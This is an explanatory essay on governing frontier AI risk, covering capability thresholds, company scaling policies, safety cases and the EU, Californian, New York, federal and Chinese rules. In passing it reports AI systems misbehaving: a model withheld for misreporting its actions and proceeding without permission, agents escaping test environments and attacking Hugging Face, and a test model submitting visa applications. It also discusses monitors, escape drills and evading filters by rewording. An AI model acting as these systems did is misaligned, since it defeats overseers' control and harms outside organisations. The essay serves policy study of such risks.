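### A hundred deaths a year

Suppose a society decides that one model may add at most 100 expected deaths a year from biological attack, and that such an attack would kill a million people. The model may then add at most 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the annual probability of an attack. All figures in this example are invented.

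Suppose researchers estimate that a model able to guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus would add one chance in 1,000 if it had no safeguards. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times the limit, so the safeguards must cut the added risk by 90%. The ability to guide the graduate becomes the capability threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it must make the 90% cut. The developer can test its next model for that ability without estimating the whole risk again.

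The 100 deaths are a choice, so they can be unwise but not inaccurate. The million is uncertain, though past epidemics offer some guidance. The least certain number is the one in 1,000. It depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them fail at present for lack of knowledge, and how much the model would help. For example, it could come from ten groups a year, each with an extra one in 10,000 chance of success. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the results look like this:

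| True added risk without safeguards | Expected deaths a year without safeguards | With safeguards that remove 90% | Cut needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The developer in the bottom row exceeds the limit tenfold despite meeting every requirement. In the top row, it inconveniences many honest biologists without any benefit.

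Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors, each judging one stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate, but the assessors' errors multiply. If the chance of an attack is the product of the probabilities of five stages, and each assessor's figure is half what it should be, the result is 1/32 of the correct value.

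The 90% is also hard to check. Even if a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, somebody who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt is independent. So the developer also has to notice the first 20 attempts and close the account.

### The companies' own tiers

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. For each, it lists the company's own plan and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to show:

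| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with a basic science background to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present filters, vetting of users and security | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to design new ones | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | The same is true of well-funded groups |
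| Commit sabotage, from a position of trust, that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the model's abilities, its tendencies and how the company monitors it | The model will not do so |
| Replace all of the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and check all critical development work, and publish reports that an outsider has reviewed | States, the company's own staff and the model itself could not readily use it to cause a catastrophe |

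Anthropic says it can't commit to the last column on its own, because if one careful developer stopped while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks being honest about this is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on, and describes the new policy's basic principle as flexibility. Both may be right, but nobody is required to follow the last column, which is the one that would limit the risk to the public.

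OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two tiers, High and Critical. The company can't release a model rated High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for cyberattacks as vague and argues that nobody can tell how much assurance would be enough.

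Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and pairs them with security against model theft and limits on the model's use. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

### Astra reaches the top tier

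OpenAI's Critical tier had its first real test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, belonged in that tier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical for cyberattacks if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

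OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it acted on the possibility, as it had with biology in 2025. It isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. On 18 August, a significant number of those projects, and of other cyber research projects, were still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and started to release Astra two days later, but only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities. The top tier therefore led to about four weeks of restrictions and a narrower release rather than a ban.

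OpenAI did refuse to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but for a different reason. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A capability threshold would not have caught this, because it covers what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A risk threshold would in principle cover both, since a model that deceives its users is more likely to cause harm with whatever abilities it has.

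### Who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether a model goes ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust that elects some board members. The board and the trust must both approve a risk assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

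Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and three of those revisions altered a threshold. In July it changed the threshold for a doubling of AI progress, so that a model that greatly sped up research would not cross it if other obstacles slowed research down by as much. Anthropic says it wants to catch runaway acceleration, which wouldn't be happening in that case. This is sensible enough, but the company redefined the limit while its own models were approaching it.

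At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, and that the new safeguards would be tougher. Companies can tighten or loosen their own rules without permission from the people exposed to the risk.

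### Safety cases

Both companies have been moving from fixed lists of safeguards towards arguments that their systems are safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people.

A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model will not attack anyone outside the company during training. It might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if it did, and that an engineer could then stop it in time. To support the first step, it could offer records of strong models trying and failing to break out, and for the last, the results of timed drills. A reviewer can then challenge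 a single step. If every drill took place on a weekday morning, the results are weak evidence that an engineer could stop an escape in time on a weekend. A checklist might show only that the developer ran drills, so a reviewer could miss this gap.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documents "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures in the guidelines:

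- Developers should stop rewarding models for cheating in training, and penalise those that try to exploit the test environment.
- They should track whether a model recognises tests, with a set level at which training stops.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its thoughts from them.
- Nobody should be able to alter the records of what agents did, which makes it harder for agents to cover their tracks.
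- A monitor should alert a person on call and pause a suspicious run automatically.

Thezvi isn't sure this would be enough, but thinks a company that really did all of it would be "miles ahead" of present practice. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced its own safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. It names the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers. A developer can still learn from writing a safety case that it judges itself, but outsiders have less reason to trust its conclusion.

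### Does size measure danger?

The first step of the tiered system is the easiest to criticize, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Anthropic gives the example of efficiency tripling each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three, which is below both of the usual legal thresholds. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers, and most of that improvement may not show up in a count of training operations.

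One remedy is to lower or update the threshold, and another is to repeat the tests as the model improves. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips, or after six months of improvements to a finished model.

OpenAI has suggested a different measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A perplexity of ten means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it had to choose between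 ten equally likely continuations. Because perplexity measures how well the model predicts, it would reflect the gains from a more efficient training method even if that method used fewer operations.

In InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity still misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. He also says the scores are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

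A rough threshold may be good enough if it only selects models for testing. A regulator should set it low, because making a developer test a harmless model is a smaller mistake than letting a dangerous one go untested. A rough threshold is much harder to justify if exceeding it immediately triggers heavy duties.

SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and submit to outside audits, and the state could have sued them. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and would have applied strict standards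 to even the most basic functions of a large system.

Newsom's point about small models is fair, especially in biology, where a narrow program for designing molecules may need little computation. That is a reason to add rules for such programs, but it doesn't justify exempting large general models. His argument about risky settings works better for hiring or medical software than for a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which no customer had deployed. The lighter law he signed the next year also starts from the amount of computation used in training.

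### Models inside the company

A rule that applies only after a model is released would not have covered that attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets American and European rules. It covers released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases that involve evading oversight.

Tests before release can also miss problems that appear when people put a model to work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some employees use a model built for very long tasks, then paused their access because the model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures and restored limited access. It counts this as a success for introducing models gradually, and it probably was, but employees were working with an inadequately tested model before the pause.

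Checkpoints could be put earlier, and OpenAI's Critical tier already applies during development. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated systems in which it trains new ones. Anthropic's policy covers an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those the company has already analysed in public. But Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and then has 30 days to publish an analysis. The attack on Hugging Face took three days, so a similar incident could be over well before the analysis is due.

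### The incentive to estimate low

If a high estimate of risk means delay, a company gains from a low one, which it could reach without lying. In the worked example, lowering the estimate of added risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 removes the need for any safeguards, and reasonable experts might disagree by that much. Koessler and colleagues warn that the calculation would also give the convenient estimate a "veneer of plausibility".

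Capability tests leave less room for this, though more than they used to. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so that less would depend on that conclusion.

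OpenAI's treatment of Astra suggests a partial solution, which is to make developers apply a tier's safeguards whenever they can't rule out that a model belongs there. Uncertainty then counts against release, which gives a company a reason to test properly. The company still decides when it has ruled something out, so outside checks matter. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. But it requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits important information, or when the company's trust asks for one. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

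### Rules for the developer instead of the model

Several of these objections are weaker if the duties apply to the company. A law could cover any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research, and make it responsible for everything it trains and runs. The company would still be covered if it found a more efficient method or divided one large training run into several small ones. Its unreleased models would be covered from the start. A student testing a clever idea on a rented chip would fall below the spending threshold and have nothing to file.

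Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each covers the company's models and activities as of a certain date, whereas a system card covers one release. A company-wide report can also address issues that aren't specific to one model, such as how well the company secures its computers or whether an employee could remove a model's safeguards unnoticed.

Spending is a poor measure of danger too. A large company may spend its billion on parcel-sorting software, while a company just below the threshold might train a dangerous model. Developers could also stay under the threshold by moving work into subsidiaries, unless the law counted their spending together. And if a small group downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards, a rule for large developers can apply only to the company that published the model.

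Regulators could use a company's size to decide whether it must admit inspectors, and tests of each model to decide what the company must do next. A large parcel company with low-risk models could then satisfy the inspectors in an afternoon. Regulators would still need a separate filter for individual models to catch a small developer with a dangerous one.

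## Which controls bind developers now?

To decide which rules apply, the European Union classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them, while California considers both that computation and the developer's revenue. The duties and the penalties for breaching them differ a good deal from place to place.

### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, mostly classifies AI by its use. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, and sets lighter transparency rules for some others. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

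The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately, at two levels, because a chatbot that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus has no single use. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the lower threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> training operations. Developers of models above it must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

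The upper level applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act's definition, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers risks that are specific to highly capable models, have a significant impact on the European market and can spread widely. The impact may come from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it also covers harms short of catastrophe.

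The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in the upper level if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission may also place a smaller model there, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This partly answers Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too, though a narrow program for designing molecules wouldn't be covered because it isn't general-purpose.

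The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only five to 15 companies would fall into the upper level. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its power to change the threshold, or to find a better measure. If it does neither, its staff may spend their time on models well behind the frontier.

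Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of these models four duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

The second duty, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, covers only risks "at Union level", so a developer owes the farmer in Malawi nothing under this article. The farmer may still benefit, because CSET thinks companies are unlikely to train separate models for different markets when training is so expensive. The duty covers risks from a model's sale and use and also from its development, which became important after the Hugging Face attack.

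### A limit that the developer chooses

The Act doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk or how far to reduce it. The Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025 to fill the gap. Developers who sign European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to a procedure for each model in the upper level:

1. The company writes a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers. It must always cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For these, it defines the tiers by measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do. The company also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.
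2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin of safety in case, for example, the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do.
4. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before going any further. That may mean withholding the model, restricting it or recalling it.
5. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and names the conditions under which the justification would fail. It normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

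The fourth step requires a company to stop developing, using or selling a model if its risk is unacceptable, but the company decides what counts as acceptable. It doesn't have to give a number, since the code allows estimates such as "moderate" or "unlikely". One company could rule out any chance of catastrophe above one in a million, while another accepted any chance it considered "unlikely", which might mean 1% or 20%. Both could satisfy the code if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

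CSET defends this arrangement by arguing that a company has to set its criteria in advance and so can't loosen them just before a release. This offers only limited protection, because the company may rewrite its framework later if it records what it changed and why. The AI Office would know about the change, since it must receive the full text within five business days, but the public might not. CSET points out that companies need to publish summaries only under limited conditions, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

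A company may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must still obey the Act. *Article 55* then requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". CSET says signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume they had obeyed the law. But the code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. In principle, the Commission could find that a company had carried out every step and still left too much risk.

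### What the Commission has done with its powers

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, 3% is $1.5 billion. This is a serious penalty, but the maximum percentage for a company that sells a "nudification" app is more than twice as high.

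The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe. He found the office very cooperative before August. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the experts behind the code had asked for.

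In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) explained that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some argue it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. He said this happened at Hugging Face. Under that approach, a company might still take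 more care beforehand to avoid a fine, but it would have no duty to show anyone that its test environment was secure.

The Commission has a stronger argument. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the case who said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act has exemptions for research. Article 55's reference to "development" supports that view. But if a court gave priority to the exemptions, only the code would cover most of what happens inside a company before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta never did.

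In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was studying the replies. It has therefore not yet tested its reading of the Act in court, and the first case may involve a model that was not on sale in Europe.

### California

California's SB 53 is narrower than the European law and much more precise about whom it covers. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any developer that trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. The main duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which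 together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Including affiliates makes it harder to avoid these duties by using a small subsidiary. Smaller developers must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A model that cheated a million people out of $2,000 each in separate scams would therefore not meet the definition, even though it did $2 billion of damage. The law also excludes falls in share prices and harm from information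 that anyone could have found elsewhere.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also cover models that only its own staff use, and normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those risks every three months. California covers internal models more clearly than the AI Act does, although these summaries are confidential.

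The law requires a large developer to describe its risk thresholds but doesn't set them, so it doesn't limit the risk directly. It can make a company's promises legally binding, because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. If a company writes that it won't release a model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and then releases one, the state could take it to court. But the state would find it almost impossible to penalize a rival that released the same model after promising only to "consider the risks carefully," so the law may encourage companies to promise less.

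A company can also change a promise it would otherwise break, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. All three changes that Anthropic made to its thresholds this year would have been lawful if it met that condition.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The company in the earlier example, with $50 billion in sales, would have to commit 1,500 violations to owe as much as the maximum European fine. The attorney general has no routine inspections to rely on. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, argues that the state will have to enforce the law through press reports, tips from whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

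The protection for whistleblowers is probably the best part of the enforcement. A company can't punish employees whose job is to assess, manage or address safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. If one of them sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections don't cover other staff, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

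### Would anyone have had to report the July attack?

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August.

The deadline probably didn't apply. Most of the definition covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe, and nobody died at Hugging Face. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is an exception for tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so a prosecutor could argue that the exception didn't apply. But OpenAI could reply that breaking out of a test environment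 isn't the same as deceiving the company that runs it.

Legislators made the definition this narrow on purpose. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, they amended the bill so that several types of incident count only if they cause harm. This saves companies from reporting every fault, but aviation investigators use near misses to prevent crashes. For a catastrophic risk, near misses may be the only evidence available in time to prevent the harm.

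### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. If the July attack counted as an incident, the deadline under this rule would have been 23 July. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

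The version that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but it would have let a court find a risk too high even if the developer's own framework allowed it. Legislators dropped the ban in their agreement with Hochul.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. This addresses ARI's complaint about California, since someone outside the company will look at its records every year without waiting for a leak. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could pass it even if that framework is very weak.

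California's legislators have also considered two bills on who is qualified to carry out audits. In the versions they debated in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers' safety practices. Neither version set a limit on how large the risk could be.

### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state laws on AI, but its best-known attempt failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the state laws stand unless Congress passes a statute that displaces them or a court strikes them down.

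California's SB 53 was written with federal rules in mind. It gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. Even without pre-emption, the state can recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, and developers that follow that standard don't have to report twice. This seems sensible, and it weakens the complaint that companies will be overwhelmed by conflicting paperwork.

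The effect of a federal law would depend mainly on its terms. If Congress copied SB 53 and let states add to it, people in the other 49 states would gain some protection. If it instead forbade states to go further, Illinois would lose its audits, and no state could require more than California's reporting rules.

### The White House accord

At the federal level, the Trump administration has preferred promises to rules. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control:

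- controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord's first layer applies during training and includes making sure that models don't hack into systems or otherwise gain access in unintended ways. On paper, the accord deals with the July attack more directly than the AI Act or SB 53. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

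The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls on models' behaviour, including unexpected access to computer systems |
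| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, which is a little odd. A company could miss every date in the accord without a fine or other penalty, as long as it was honest about doing so. Lying about it might violate SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

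Voluntary commitments can still change behaviour. The six companies will be able to compare themselves with one another, and an auditor's bad report could alarm investors if it became public. The signatories accepted that making the measures law may eventually make sense, so the accord might serve as a draft. But Anthropic's pledge to pause was also voluntary, and the company dropped it under competitive pressure. A shared accord is less exposed to that pressure as long as none of the six decides that the others are cheating.

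The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and that one leader is to build a system for reporting breaches and hacks. Their first case was a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is hard to tell what its leaders would do to a company that reported late.

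The federal government has influenced some releases in 2026 by other means, which come closer to licensing.

### China

China's rules for AI services mainly address what the services tell the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, leads enforcement, and officials can order a provider to suspend its service.

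Unlike the Western laws, the Chinese system has numerical pass marks. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer and give acceptable answers to at least 90% of another sample. The list of unacceptable content starts with violations of "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy. The tests don't measure whether a model is capable of dangerous acts such as breaking into a power grid.

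The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, warns about catastrophic risks, including loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and not law. The Interim Measures exclude research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered an unreleased model like OpenAI's. DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore face stricter checks on what their chatbots may say about politics than on what their research models might do in a laboratory.

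### Limits and paperwork

| Rule | Status | Main demands on frontier developers | Who decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code must stop if a risk is unacceptable | The developer, though the Commission can object |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The developer |
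| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | The audit duty sets no level |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The developer |
| China, Interim Measures | In force | Assess and register many public services before launch | The pass marks cover content, not catastrophe |

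None of these rules limits the chance of catastrophe that a developer may impose on the public. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers to reduce the risk, and the Commission can fine them or keep a model off the market, but the developer proposes the limit. The American rules mostly require developers to describe the risk, report it or have someone audit how they manage it. A company that estimated a 10% chance of human extinction from its next model could publish the figure, pass its audit and release the model without breaking SB 53, provided its own framework allowed it.

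## Should developers need permission to train or release a model?

Under a licensing law, a developer could not release a model until it had persuaded a public authority to approve the release. A disclosure rule such as SB 53 lets a developer go ahead provided it describes what it is doing, and an audit requirement adds an outsider who checks the description. Under either rule, a government that wants to stop a model has to find legal grounds and prove them, perhaps while people are already using the model.

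The choice between a disclosure rule and a licensing rule matters most when neither side can prove its case, as in most disputes about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. In those disputes, a disclosure rule lets the release go ahead, while a licensing rule stops it.

### Drugs and reactors

An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective. Before testing the drug on people, the company has to send the FDA its plans, and it may start after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. Like an AI developer, a drug company knows more about its product than anyone else and profits from selling it, so it makes sense for the company to produce the evidence.

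But drug trials work because researchers can give the finished drug to a few thousand volunteers and count the side effects. They can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that way. A bad drug also mostly harms the patients who take it, and harms nobody while it is still in the laboratory.

Nuclear licensing is a closer analogy to AI on these last two points. A reactor accident would harm people living nearby, and the danger begins when the operator starts the reactor, whether or not the plant sells any electricity. The traditional American procedure therefore requires a permit to build the plant and then a licence to run it. The equivalents for AI would be permission to train a model and permission to use it.

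The comparison with reactors fails because engineers can calculate fairly well how a reactor will behave before they build it, while developers mostly find out what a model can do by training it. An authority that licensed training would instead have to judge the kinds of precautions that failed in July, such as how well a company isolates its test systems and how quickly it can stop its agents.

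### From a proposal to a practice

The American debate about licensing AI goes back to 2023. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that he wanted an agency to license AI above a certain level of ability. In July, Anderljung and colleagues set out what a system of regulation might contain: a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards. They considered licences as one way to enforce them, and pointed out that a licence can prevent a failure, while fines come after one. Developers would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. The paper listed industry capture of the regulator among the dangers of its proposal.

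Two years later a Senate bill took up the idea, proposing to keep advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill has not become law.

In 2026 the Trump administration came close to licensing without a new statute. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Two members of Congress who welcomed the order in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described participation as voluntary. The order also states that it cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,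 or permitting requirement".

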